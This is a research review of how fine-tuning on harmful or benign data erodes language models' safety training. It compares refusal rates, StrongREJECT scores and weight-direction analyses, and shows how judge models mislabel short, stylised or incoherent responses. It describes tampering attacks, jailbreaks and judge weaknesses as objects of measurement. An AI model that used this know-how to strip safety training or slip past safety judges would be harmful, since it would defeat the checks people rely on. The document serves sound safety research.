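Someone who studied only Llama might conclude that instruction training makes a model easier to corrupt, while someone who studied only Qwen might conclude that it offers some protection. But a StrongREJECT score combines how often a model refuses with how good its harmful answers are. GPT-4o-mini rated refusal and answer quality separately, scoring the answers from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing they were.

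| Model, base → instruct | Refusal rate | Specificity | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 20% → 12% | 4.33 → 4.71 | not given |
| Llama 3, 8B | 10% → 10% | 4.78 → 4.82 | 4.71 → 4.75 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 9% → 15% | 4.76 → 4.60 | 4.65 → 4.51 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 10% → 11% | 4.80 → 4.73 | 4.72 → 4.64 |

The two 8B Llama models refused equally often, so the instruct version's slightly higher score comes from better answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that skill at following instructions survives the tampering and makes the harmful answers more useful. They apply this explanation to the whole Llama family, but it can't fully explain the 1B result, because the 1B instruct model also refused less often. In Qwen3, the difference came from both refusals and answer quality at 4B, and mostly from answer quality at 8B.

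This breakdown explains how the scores came to differ but not why post-training had opposite effects in the two families. Some of the Qwen3 base models may already have had safety training, as the four refusals from Qwen3-4B suggest. If so, "base" and "instruct" mean different things in the two families. Model size also affects the scores. The smallest Qwen3 base model and the 8B one refused at nearly the same rate, but the smallest scored 0.76 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, against 0.84 for the 8B model, because it was worse at writing harmful answers.

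For their benign data, Hossain and colleagues used passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books, rather than questions and answers. Training on these passages gives a base model more of the kind of text it originally learned from, but it trains an instruct model to continue text rather than reply to a user. If an instruct model drifted towards its base after this training, the data's format could be responsible, and a benign dataset such as Dolly might not have the same effect.

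### Is the difference between instruct and base weights a safety direction?

Some researchers look for reversion in the weights instead of the answers. They subtract the base model's weights from the instruct model's,

Δ_A = W_instruct − W_base,

and treat the result as the direction of safety. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *AsFT*, for instance, define an "alignment direction" as the difference in weights between an aligned model and an unaligned one. A fine-tuning update that points against Δ_A then looks like one that undoes safety training.

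But Δ_A contains everything the model learned between the two checkpoints, including how to follow instructions, what tone to use and how to lay out an answer. Ponkshe and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5 1.5B solved 21% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as a base model and 47% as an instruct model, so the weight difference that made it safer also made it better at mathematics.

The cosine between an update and Δ_A, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, could rank a harmless change of style as worse than a loss of safety. Suppose Δ_A has length 1 and consists of two perpendicular parts, a style part of length 0.98 and a safety part of length 0.2. A dataset that only moves the model's style back towards that of the base model would give a cosine of −0.98, while one that only removes the model's safety would give −0.2. Benign data written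 in a plain, terse manner could easily be the first dataset, and harmful data written in a fluent assistant's voice could be the second.

Ponkshe and colleagues, in a paper earlier titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, tested whether such differences isolate safety. They broke Δ_A into directions ranked by how much of the difference each accounts for. Then they fine-tuned the instruct models on harmful examples or mathematics problems, and kept only the part of each update along the top-ranked directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should have captured more of the harmful update than of the mathematical one.

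Measured by squared size, the top directions held about as much of either update as randomly chosen directions did, but they had more influence on behaviour. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the top quarter of the directions preserved 46% of the rise in harmfulness and 43% of the gain in mathematics, compared with about 20% of each for random directions. The researchers conclude that these directions matter for learning in general, and that safety is entangled with usefulness.

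Their own results for Llama-2 7B fit this conclusion less well. The top quarter of directions preserved 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For the gain in mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%, so the advantage over random directions was much larger for harmfulness. This difference may be noise, because the mathematics figures rest on a change of one percentage point in accuracy, but the results don't show that the directions amplify both kinds of learning equally.

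The researchers also trained base models on safe answers alone, hoping to get a purer safety direction, and reached the same conclusion. But these models were not very safe. The Llama-2 version still scored 3.54 out of 5 for harmfulness, so the difference between its weights and the base model's can hardly contain much safety. The researchers also repeated their weight analyses on a model they had safety-trained with direct preference optimisation, and the results held.

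In another experiment, they measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap. The harmful and mathematical updates overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with Δ_A. That is weak evidence that harmful and benign fine-tuning share a mechanism, because the two updates also shared a starting model, an optimiser and a learning rate, while Δ_A came from the developers' much longer post-training. The overlap score also ignores sign, so it can show whether two kinds of training change the same parts of a model, but not whether one undoes the other. An update that strengthens safety training gets the same score as one that exactly reverses it, because both have the same directions.

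So the study gives good reason to distrust Δ_A as a measure of safety. It gives weaker reason to believe that no separate safety direction exists, because it doesn't rule out directions that these methods can't find.

### Does fine-tuning pull a model back to an earlier state?

Poppi and Lukas propose in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) that the long early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour, and that later safety training moves the model only a short distance away from it. On their account, further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to move the model back towards that behaviour.

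They defined a reversion direction from the model's training history and tracked how its internal representations drifted during fine-tuning. They measured the cosine between the drift and this direction, which, unlike an overlap score, distinguishes moving towards the earlier state from moving away. The cosine was 0.429 after one update and 0.647 by step 20. Squaring 0.647 gives 0.42, so by step 20 about 42% of the squared length of the drift lay along this one direction.

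Poppi and Lukas compared these cosines with those of random directions, and every one exceeded the 99th percentile. This is a low bar, because the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.016 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example. Real changes to a model are not random, and two unrelated kinds of training might well produce drifts with a far higher cosine than that. A stricter check would compare the drift with other directions from the model's own history, such as one that captures a change of style.

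The stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction. This reduced harmfulness after fine-tuning from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of task performance. Movement in that direction therefore seems to cause some of the damage. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that this is the only safety direction, or that they have observed the dominant behaviour directly.

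Comparing benign and harmful data requires knowing whether harmful data move a model in the same direction as benign data. The paper's abstract presents reversion as an effect of harmless data and gives no figures for harmful data, so these results can't show whether they do. A more informative experiment would train separate copies of the same starting model on benign and harmful data, measure both drifts against the same reversion direction, and block that direction in both arms. If blocking protected the model against benign data but not harmful data, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

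### Adding a known amount of safety training

Researchers who start from a released instruct model usually don't know exactly what safety training it received. Huang and colleagues avoided this by building their own starting models. They first trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on a cleaned version of Alpaca to teach them to follow instructions. They then safety-trained the models on safe answers written by another model, and finally fine-tuned them on unsafe answers or on Alpaca again.

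This gives the researcher much more control, since they can change the amount and variety of safety training one at a time. The checkpoint from just before the safety training is a natural reference model. Subtracting its weights from those of the safety-trained model leaves out the initial instruction training, though the difference still includes the style of the safe answers.

Huang and colleagues used this control to vary the safety data, making four sets of safe answers that ranged from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models that had learned from the more uniform answers lost their safety faster, even when compared at equal safety rates. This happened whether the later training used unsafe answers or Alpaca. A property of the starting model thus affected its vulnerability to harmful and benign data in the same direction, as one would expect if both kinds of data eroded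 safety through at least part of the same mechanism.

The benign arm has a weakness, however, because the models had already trained on Alpaca during the initial stage. Huang and colleagues treat Alpaca as unrelated to safety, so they attribute any loss of safety to the model's tendency to spring back. But they also report that models adapt faster to data they have seen before, so returning to Alpaca may have made these models spring back more strongly than a new benign dataset would have. Using different benign datasets for the initial instruction training and the later fine-tuning would remove this problem.

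Matching the refusal rates of two different starting models doesn't make them equivalent, because their earlier training can still affect how they respond to the same data. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until each model's safety rate was within half a percentage point of where it had begun. When they repeated the safety training, the models that had originally received more of it relearned faster.

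This approach is less realistic. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, with limited data and learning rates 20 to 40 times lower than those Qi and colleagues used on Alpaca. Commercial chat models also go through preference training, often on a far larger scale, and Huang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their theory holds for such models. Fine-tuning may erode light safety training differently from extensive safety training.

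Openly documented models such as Olmo 3 offer a compromise, because their developers release checkpoints from several stages of realistic training. A researcher could start both the benign and the harmful fine-tuning from the final instruct model, then compare the results with the base model and the intermediate checkpoints. Those checkpoints won't isolate the effect of safety training, because Olmo's developers mixed safety examples into the general instruction data, so the researcher would still need to train a version of the model without those examples.

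## What does a refusal rate leave out?

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It leaves out what the model wrote in response to the rest, so two models with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in how much they would help someone do harm. This matters when comparing fine-tuning on harmful and benign data, because only the harmful data contain examples of harmful answers. If the resulting models differ mainly in how they answer the requests they don't refuse, a researcher who counts only refusals may find no difference.

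### Three ways to score a response

Keyword matching is the simplest method. A program searches each response for a list of typical refusal phrases, such as "Sorry, I can't". If it finds one, the response counts as safe; otherwise it counts as a successful attack.

The result depends heavily on the list. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives two examples of unhelpful responses that a short list would miscount as successful attacks, "I think it's illegal to do so" and a string of hash signs. The list that Kim and colleagues used includes the word "illegal", so the first response would count as safe, but so would detailed instructions that mentioned that the activity was illegal.

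Keyword matching is also a poor way to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, because the base model hasn't learned the stock refusal phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports a test of Gemma models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For the base model, keyword matching put the refusal rate at 0.4%, while the classifier Llama Guard 3 put it at 3.2%. For the fine-tuned models, keyword matching usually gave the higher rate. Llama Guard was not designed to detect refusals, so neither method gives a true count, but the change in which method gave the higher rate suggests that keyword matching undercounts refusals in base models.

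A compliance classifier is a language model that reads the request and the response together and decides whether the response complies. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines compliance as providing substantial content that directly assists with the request. A response that apologises and then gives the instructions therefore counts as compliance, while one that says "Sure, here is my response" and adds nothing useful counts as a refusal. This definition is stricter than counting every response without a refusal phrase as compliance, but it still counts a barely adequate answer the same as an expert one.

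A graded score measures how harmful the response is. The 1-to-5 scale that Qi and colleagues used is one example. Another is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed to measure how useful a response would be to someone with a harmful goal. A judge model answers three questions about each response. The wording appears in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026): whether the model explicitly refused (0 or 1), how convincing the response was (1 to 5) and how specific it was (1 to 5). After rescaling the last two answers to run from 0 to 1, the score is

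score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0 because the first factor is 0. A response that is entirely vague and unconvincing also scores 0, even if the model did not refuse.

Researchers often turn a graded scale into a rate by choosing a cut-off, but their cut-offs differ. Qi and colleagues count only responses rated 5 as harmful, as do Leong and colleagues, who also report the average rating. *DataShield* counts responses rated 4 or 5. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests, each rated 1, and gives 60 answers that are all rated 4. The harmfulness rate is 0% if only 5s count and 60% if 4s count too, and the average rating is 2.8.

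### Equal refusal rates, unequal answers

Suppose two models each refuse 40 of 100 harmful requests. Model A gives vague answers to the other 60, and model B gives specific ones. For simplicity, all of a model's answers get the same ratings in the table.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 40 | 40 |
| Requests answered | 60 | 60 |
| Specificity, rating → rescaled | 2 → 0.25 | 5 → 1.00 |
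| Convincingness, rating → rescaled | 2 → 0.25 | 4 → 0.75 |
| Score for each answer | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Average over all 100 requests | 0.15 | 0.525 |

Both models have a refusal rate of 40%, but model B's average StrongREJECT score is 3.5 times model A's. If model A had been fine-tuned on benign data and model B on harmful data, a study that reported only refusals would have found no difference between the effects of the two kinds of data.

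Souly and colleagues measured how far a count of non-refusals can be from human judgment. They collected 1,361 responses to harmful requests, most of which they had disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Five people rated how harmful the responses were, and the researchers converted the median rating to a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. Its ranking of the jailbreaks also had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks that looked most effective by keyword matching tended to be among the less effective ones.

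The error is probably smaller for fine-tuned models that answer plainly worded requests, because many jailbreaks garble the request and so produce empty answers. But it can still distort a comparison between datasets. In the default runs of Kim and colleagues, the attack success rate by keyword matching was 45.77% after training on identity-shifting data and 15.96% after training on Dolly, a ratio of 2.9. The average GPT-4o ratings were 3.213 and 1.594, and the ratio of the amounts above the minimum rating of 1 was 3.7.

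The two scores for the identity-shifting data are also hard to reconcile. If every response without a refusal phrase had been rated 5 and every other response 1, the average would have been

1 + 4 × 0.4577 = 2.83.

The actual average was higher, so GPT-4o must have rated some of the responses that keyword matching counted as safe above 1, assuming it rated the same responses. The same calculation for Dolly gives a maximum of 1.64, and the actual average of 1.594 is below it. Keyword matching may therefore have undercounted harmful responses more in the identity-shifting arm than in the Dolly arm, though we can't determine from the ratings alone how harmful those responses were.

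The model that refuses most often may not give the safest answers. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 models they had trained in different ways to withstand harmful fine-tuning. After an attack, one model had the lowest harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation tool, but a different model refused most often. This is weak evidence because they used only ten prompts and trained each model once.

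### When a lower score means a less capable model

A graded score can also differ between two models that are equally willing to answer. Suppose models C and D each refuse 10 of 100 harmful requests. C's answers get 5 for both specificity and convincingness, so its average score is 0.90. D has lost some general ability because its learning rate was too high, and it would answer harmless requests equally poorly. Its answers get 3 on both scales, or 0.5 after rescaling, so its average is 0.45. A researcher who read the scores as a measure of remaining safety would wrongly conclude that D had kept much more of it than C.

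This happens because a model's average StrongREJECT score is the product of two quantities:

average score = share of requests answered × average quality of those answers.

The score alone can't show whether refusals or answer quality changed. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model that Hossain and colleagues tested scored 0.76 and the largest scored 0.84. The models refused 12% and 10% of requests, so dividing each score by the share of requests answered gives an average answer quality of about 0.86 and 0.93. Roughly three quarters of the gap between the scores therefore comes from answer quality, and the rest from refusals. Hossain and colleagues warn that a small model's lower score could be mistaken for resistance to tampering when the model is simply less capable.

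Capability can also collapse while the harmfulness score stays high. When Hossain and colleagues set no limit on capability loss, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest StrongREJECT score got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Random guessing would get about 10%. They doubt that such a damaged model could give much practical help.

The score is probably high partly because StrongREJECT has no separate rating for accuracy. The judge is told to consider errors when it explains its reasoning, but it scores only refusal, specificity and convincingness. A confident, detailed procedure with the wrong steps could score well, especially if the judge fails to detect the errors.

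Comparing harmful and benign data therefore requires a separate measure of capability. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation (−0.39) between the change in a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy and the change in its StrongREJECT score, so neither measure can replace the other. When they raised their limit on lost accuracy from 10% to 20%, the harmfulness scores rose, most of all for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. Two studies with different limits could therefore report different amounts of damage from the same data.

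Other checks for lost ability may work better than general knowledge questions. Souly and colleagues gave jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin was already willing to answer, so any drop in its score had to come from a loss of ability. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models also tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers.

Researchers could ask each fine-tuned model for harmless instructions about as difficult as the harmful ones, then rate both for specificity and convincingness. If both sets of answers are equally poor, the model's low harmfulness score probably reflects low ability.

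### Compliance and harmfulness in the same models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared compliance and harmfulness in 80 runs of benign fine-tuning, each lasting five epochs. They fine-tuned four instruct models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on five datasets: Alpaca, school mathematics (GSM8K), two sets of science questions (ARC and Science10k) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, using a rank of 16 or 64 and adapting either two of the attention matrices or all the linear layers.

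They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources:

| Source | Prompts | How the prompts were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 | Unsafe prompts in 14 categories |
| BeaverTails-Intent | 500 | Random selection from prompts that GPT-4o had labelled as clearly harmful in intent |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | Ten unsafe requests in each of 44 categories |
| XSTest | 200 | The unsafe half of a test for excessive refusal |

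The SORRY-Bench classifier measured compliance, and Llama Guard 3 measured harmfulness. The researchers compared the two measures on the models trained on Alpaca, because models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety prompts with a single letter, which automated judges handle badly.

Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness in all four models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the models were giving safe answers that were not refusals. Some of the prompts can easily be answered this way. For example, one asks how to remove a reserved parking sign. A model that explains how has complied, but its answer contains little that a safety classifier would flag as dangerous. A refusal rate gives this answer the same weight as instructions for a poisoning.

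For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness often fell over the five epochs while compliance rose. Both trends could be real if the model answered more requests but with less harmful content. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest another possibility, that small models write less coherent responses, which makes the automated judgments less reliable. In support of this, they found that the two measures agreed more closely in larger models.

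This disagreement could make benign and harmful data seem to have opposite effects over time if one study reported harmfulness after benign training and another reported compliance after harmful training.

The choice of prompts can reverse a result even when the measure stays the same. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, Llama Guard flagged far fewer of its responses to SORRY-Bench prompts than before, but more of its responses to BeaverTails-Intent prompts. This may be because the model became safer on borderline requests and less safe on clearly harmful ones, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

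A combined score for all 1,840 prompts can't show which result is right, because it depends on how many prompts come from each benchmark. SORRY-Bench supplies 24% of the prompts and BeaverTails-Intent 27%, and different proportions could turn a small overall increase into a decrease. If a study tests a benignly trained model on one benchmark and takes its figure for harmful data from a paper that used a different benchmark, any difference it finds could come entirely from the prompts.

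Graded scores from different benchmarks can also differ. Hossain and colleagues compared the change in StrongREJECT score after tampering with the change in a score based on the 2023 rubric and prompts of Qi and colleagues. The rank correlation was 0.54, so the two scores often gave different rankings of the damage.

### More answers, but not always more toxic ones

Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of the responses to SORRY-Bench's hate-speech prompts that the classifier had labelled as compliant. They used Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. They tested one Mistral model and one Llama model, both fine-tuned on Dolly, five times after each epoch.

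Fine-tuning raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of the Mistral model's responses. The average was still only around 0.3, but some responses scored far higher. In the Llama model, average toxicity changed much less, even though compliance rose with further training. A compliance rate alone would not have shown this important difference between the two models.

One prompt asked for insults to use against a relative at a family dinner. The Mistral model wrote a list of crude insults, which scored 0.899 for toxicity. The Llama model wrote a sentence predicting trouble for the economy, which scored 0.040. The SORRY-Bench classifier labelled both responses as compliant. The label on the Llama response looks like a mistake, since the sentence contains no insult, but it shows how a model could get a high compliance rate by giving off-topic answers.

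Fraser and colleagues averaged toxicity over just the compliant responses, so the stable Llama average shows only that a typical answer didn't become more toxic. The total output of toxic text could still have grown. If a model answers 10 of 50 hateful requests before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards, with an average toxicity of 0.3 both times, it has written four times as many toxic responses.

Toxicity is also a narrow measure of harm. In another example, the Llama model refused to insult a group of foreign students and scolded the user for asking. This response scored 0.548 for toxicity, nearly as high as the 0.571 for a death threat the same model wrote on request. Polite, well-organised instructions for committing fraud would probably score close to zero. Perspective API is a reasonable choice for hate speech, but comparing harmful and benign data across many kinds of request requires a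 broader measure of content.

### Which claims about mechanism need a measure of content?

A refusal rate can support claims about refusal itself. If a model stops refusing after 20 steps on one dataset and 500 on another, the first dataset removes refusal faster, provided the other settings match and the method of counting refusals works equally well for both datasets. A refusal rate is also enough to show that an intervention, such as blocking some change to the weights, keeps a model refusing after fine-tuning.

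It can't show why the model stopped refusing. The table applies this to the three candidate mechanisms.

| Claim | What a refusal rate can show | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost recognition: the model no longer tells harmful requests from harmless ones | That it answers more harmful requests | Evidence from its activations, or from how differently it treats harmful and harmless requests |
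| Lost refusal: the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them | That it answers more harmful requests | Evidence that recognition is intact |
| Learned harm: training has pushed the model towards producing harmful content | Very little, since a model can stop refusing without becoming more inclined to write harmful content | A measure of content, with a check on general ability |

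The content of the answers can also help assess the first two claims. A model that stops refusing but warns the user and steers the answer towards something safe has probably still recognised the request as harmful. A strict refusal rate would not distinguish it from a model that wrote the dangerous instructions without caveats.

Learned harm is the hardest of the three to establish, because the two fine-tuned models usually answer different requests. Suppose a model trained on benign data answers 20 of 100 harmful requests, while one trained on harmful data answers 80. The 20 are likely to include many of the mildest requests, where even a full answer would do little damage. Comparing the average quality of the two sets of answers would mix up the effect of the training with the difficulty and severity of the requests. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both models answered,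 although there may be few of them.

The researcher also needs to know how harmful the original model's answers would have been without its refusals. One way is to disable refusal in a copy of the original model without training it on harmful answers. If the model trained on harmful data gives more specific harmful answers than this copy, it may have learned more than to stop refusing.

A model fine-tuned on harmful data could give more detailed harmful answers just because it has learned to write long, step-by-step answers, which harmful datasets often contain. Rating both the benign and harmful fine-tuned models on harmless instructions would help to separate this explanation from learned harm. If harmful training makes the model's bread recipes more detailed by the same amount as its harmful answers, it has probably learned a format. If only the harmful answers become more detailed, the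 case for learned harm is much stronger.

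## Can a judge model be trusted to score fine-tuned models?

A judge model can compare benign and harmful fine-tuning fairly only if its error rates are about the same for responses from both kinds of fine-tuned model. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because the two kinds of training change a model's writing in different ways. A model trained on harmful data may write long, numbered instructions, while one trained on benign data may write very short answers or lose coherence. If the judge mislabels one kind of writing more often, its scores can show a difference in safety that doesn't exist.

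### How judge errors create a false gap

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the two determine the rate that a study can expect to report:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

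They wrote about attacks that use prompts and left fine-tuning aside, but the equation holds for any set of responses.

Suppose two fine-tuned models each give harmful responses to 30% of requests, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 for both. Its FPR is 0.05 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. The study will report

- first model: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 30.5%
- second model: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 44.5%

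The models are equally harmful, but the judge's errors create a 14-point gap. The first figure is close to the truth only because the judge misses about as many harmful responses as it wrongly flags harmless ones.

The same errors can hide a real difference. If the first model's true rate were 46.5%, the judge would report 44.5% for both models.

When the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 17 points. The judge understates the difference but still ranks the models correctly.

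A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still score them differently when they are equally harmful, because accuracy combines false positives and false negatives. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each respond harmfully half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports harmful response rates of 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, compared with 0.76 and 0.16 on the second.

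### When a single letter counts as unsafe

The clearest example from fine-tuned models comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who got single-letter replies to their safety prompts after training models on multiple-choice questions. For a Qwen3-4B model trained on the ARC science questions, Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. These are false positives, because a bare "B" can hardly help anyone do harm.

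The version of Qwen3-4B that scored best on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 48.74%, up from 27.01% before fine-tuning. Training the same model on school mathematics lowered the rate to 8.46%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that science questions made the model far more dangerous and mathematics made it far safer.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that a harmful request followed by a single letter is too unlike the examples Llama Guard was trained on. Llama Guard's score may also reflect the request, since the reply contains so little information. But short answers don't always raise the score. After training on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no answers, the rate for Qwen3-4B was only 5.18%. Researchers therefore can't correct for short answers by subtracting a fixed amount.

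The judged harmfulness of the Qwen3-4B models also tended to rise with perplexity, which here measures how unpredictable a text is to GPT-2. High perplexity is often a sign of incoherent text. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because heavy fine-tuning could make a model both less coherent and more harmful. The researchers also read the responses, which is stronger evidence, and concluded that Llama Guard was scoring lost capability as lost safety.

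Harmful datasets rarely contain one-letter answers, so this error would mainly affect the benign arm and make benign data look worse than they are. It may also have affected Guan and colleagues' finding that benign answers of fewer than four tokens did exceptional damage. Their judge, GPT-4, may handle short replies better than Llama Guard does, but a human check would show whether it scored those replies correctly.

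Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the training task. This could work for a single model, but in a comparison the benign and harmful arms would get different tests.

### How much does writing style matter?

A judge's errors can change even when the content of a response stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The researchers then ran four judges on every version.

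The table compares the original responses with the stories. The last column uses the equation above to calculate what each judge would report if 30% of a model's responses were harmful.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Reported rate when the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 41.8% → 29.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 22.0% → 11.8% |
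| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 37.2% → 42.0% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 37.8% → 30.6% |

A model that wrote stories would appear almost 13 points safer than an equally harmful model that wrote in the original style if the HarmBench classifier scored them, but about 5 points more harmful if Llama Guard did. The choice of judge could therefore determine which arm of the experiment looked more harmful.

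Lists had a much smaller effect. They would lower the HarmBench classifier's reported rate by about 5 points and change the other judges' rates by less than 2. This is mildly reassuring, since harmful training data often contain numbered instructions.

The experiment included only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise in missed harm represents 12 responses, and some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The experiment also didn't involve fine-tuning. Rewriting isolates the effect of style well, but few fine-tuned models would change their style as sharply as a model told to write a story. The closest case in the fine-tuning studies is probably Hossain and colleagues' benign data, which were passages from books.

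Judge errors of this size can't fully explain the largest reported differences. If a judge misses at most 36% of harmful responses and flags at most 25% of harmless ones, it can create a gap of at most 36 points between two equally harmful models. Qi and colleagues found a 64-point gap between models fine-tuned on harmful data and models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Judge errors could easily account for a gap of 5 or 10 points.

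### Why some judges do little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance. It uses 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open-weight models to 100 harmful requests, posed either plainly or through one of four automated attacks. The researchers tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

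Accuracy varied with the model, the attack, the individual request and the type of harm:

- **Model:** Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.
- **Attack:** Some attacks produced responses that were much harder to judge than others, but the order depended on the model.
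- **Request:** Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%.
- **Type of harm:** Accuracy also differed between categories of harm, so a benchmark's mix of topics affects how well a judge does on it.

Changing a judge's cut-off between harmful and harmless wouldn't have helped much. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

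These accuracies don't describe how judges perform on ordinary test results, because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the data. A study of fine-tuned models also has to score many plain refusals, which are far easier to classify. If a judge correctly scores 99% of 900 plain refusals and 55% of 100 difficult responses, its overall accuracy is about 95%. This helps explain how the same judge can do well in one study and hardly better than guessing in another.

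The paper also shows how false positives inflate attack success rates. It multiplies each reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one example, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N generates many responses to each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, so each request creates many chances for a false positive.

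A fine-tuning study can run into the same problem without any attack. Suppose researchers sample 50 responses to each request and count the request as answered if the judge flags any of them. If the judge has an FPR of 1% and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one response for about 40% of the requests whose responses were all harmless. Averaging over all the responses avoids this.

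Multiplying the judge's measured rate of harmful responses by its precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses it missed. The result equals the true rate times the judge's true positive rate, so it is too low unless the judge catches every harmful response. The researchers could not measure how many StrongREJECT missed because they didn't label any responses it had rated safe.

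The study didn't fine-tune any of its models, so its accuracy figures shouldn't be applied directly to benign and harmful fine-tuning. But a judge's accuracy on plain requests can differ by 13 points between two released models, so it could also differ between two fine-tuned versions of one model.

### Checking the judge against people

The most direct check is to have people label a sample of responses from each arm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports such a check, although it compares ways of making models safer. The researchers sampled 200 responses from models before and after two kinds of safety training. Two of the researchers labelled each response without seeing which model or training method had produced it, or the judge's verdict. The main judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the human labels on 93% of the responses, compared with 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.5% for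 Llama Guard 2 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses that it had called safe. The paper concludes that its harmfulness rates are slightly too low for every method, and that the true gap between methods is probably larger than the reported one. Neither conclusion is secure. The researchers had drawn 100 responses that the judge called safe and 100 that it called unsafe, so the 13 errors mean that 13% of the "safe" responses were harmful. If the judge flagged 20% of a model's responses, the true rate would be

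0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.13 = 30.2%.

That is one and a half times the reported rate. If the judge misses the same share of harmful responses from every method, the true gap between methods is larger than reported, as the paper argues. But if the same share of its "safe" verdicts is wrong for every method, the true gap is about 14% smaller. Error rates for each method would show which assumption is closer to the truth, but the paper gives only the combined figures.

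*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies how examples in a prompt can make a model misbehave, reports human and judge results by condition. Across 320 responses, the judge had a true positive rate of 0.851 and a false positive rate of 0.011. In one condition, people found misbehaviour in 31.3% of responses and the judge in 27.5%, while in another both found it in 26.3%. The judge understated the misbehaviour rate by about 4 percentage points in the first condition and matched the human rate in the second. This difference is small, but a single overall error rate would not have shown it.

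Hiding the training arm from the people who label the responses takes almost no effort, but a distinctive writing style can still reveal which data a model was trained on. Researchers could ask the labellers to guess the arm for each response afterwards and report how often they were right.

Adding a second judge is cheaper than adding human labels, but it is a weaker check. *Beyond Creed* (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA and scored them with two judges. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.806 for Llama models, 0.722 for Gemma and 0.578 for Qwen. A similar difference between the benign and harmful arms would suggest that the responses in one are harder to judge.

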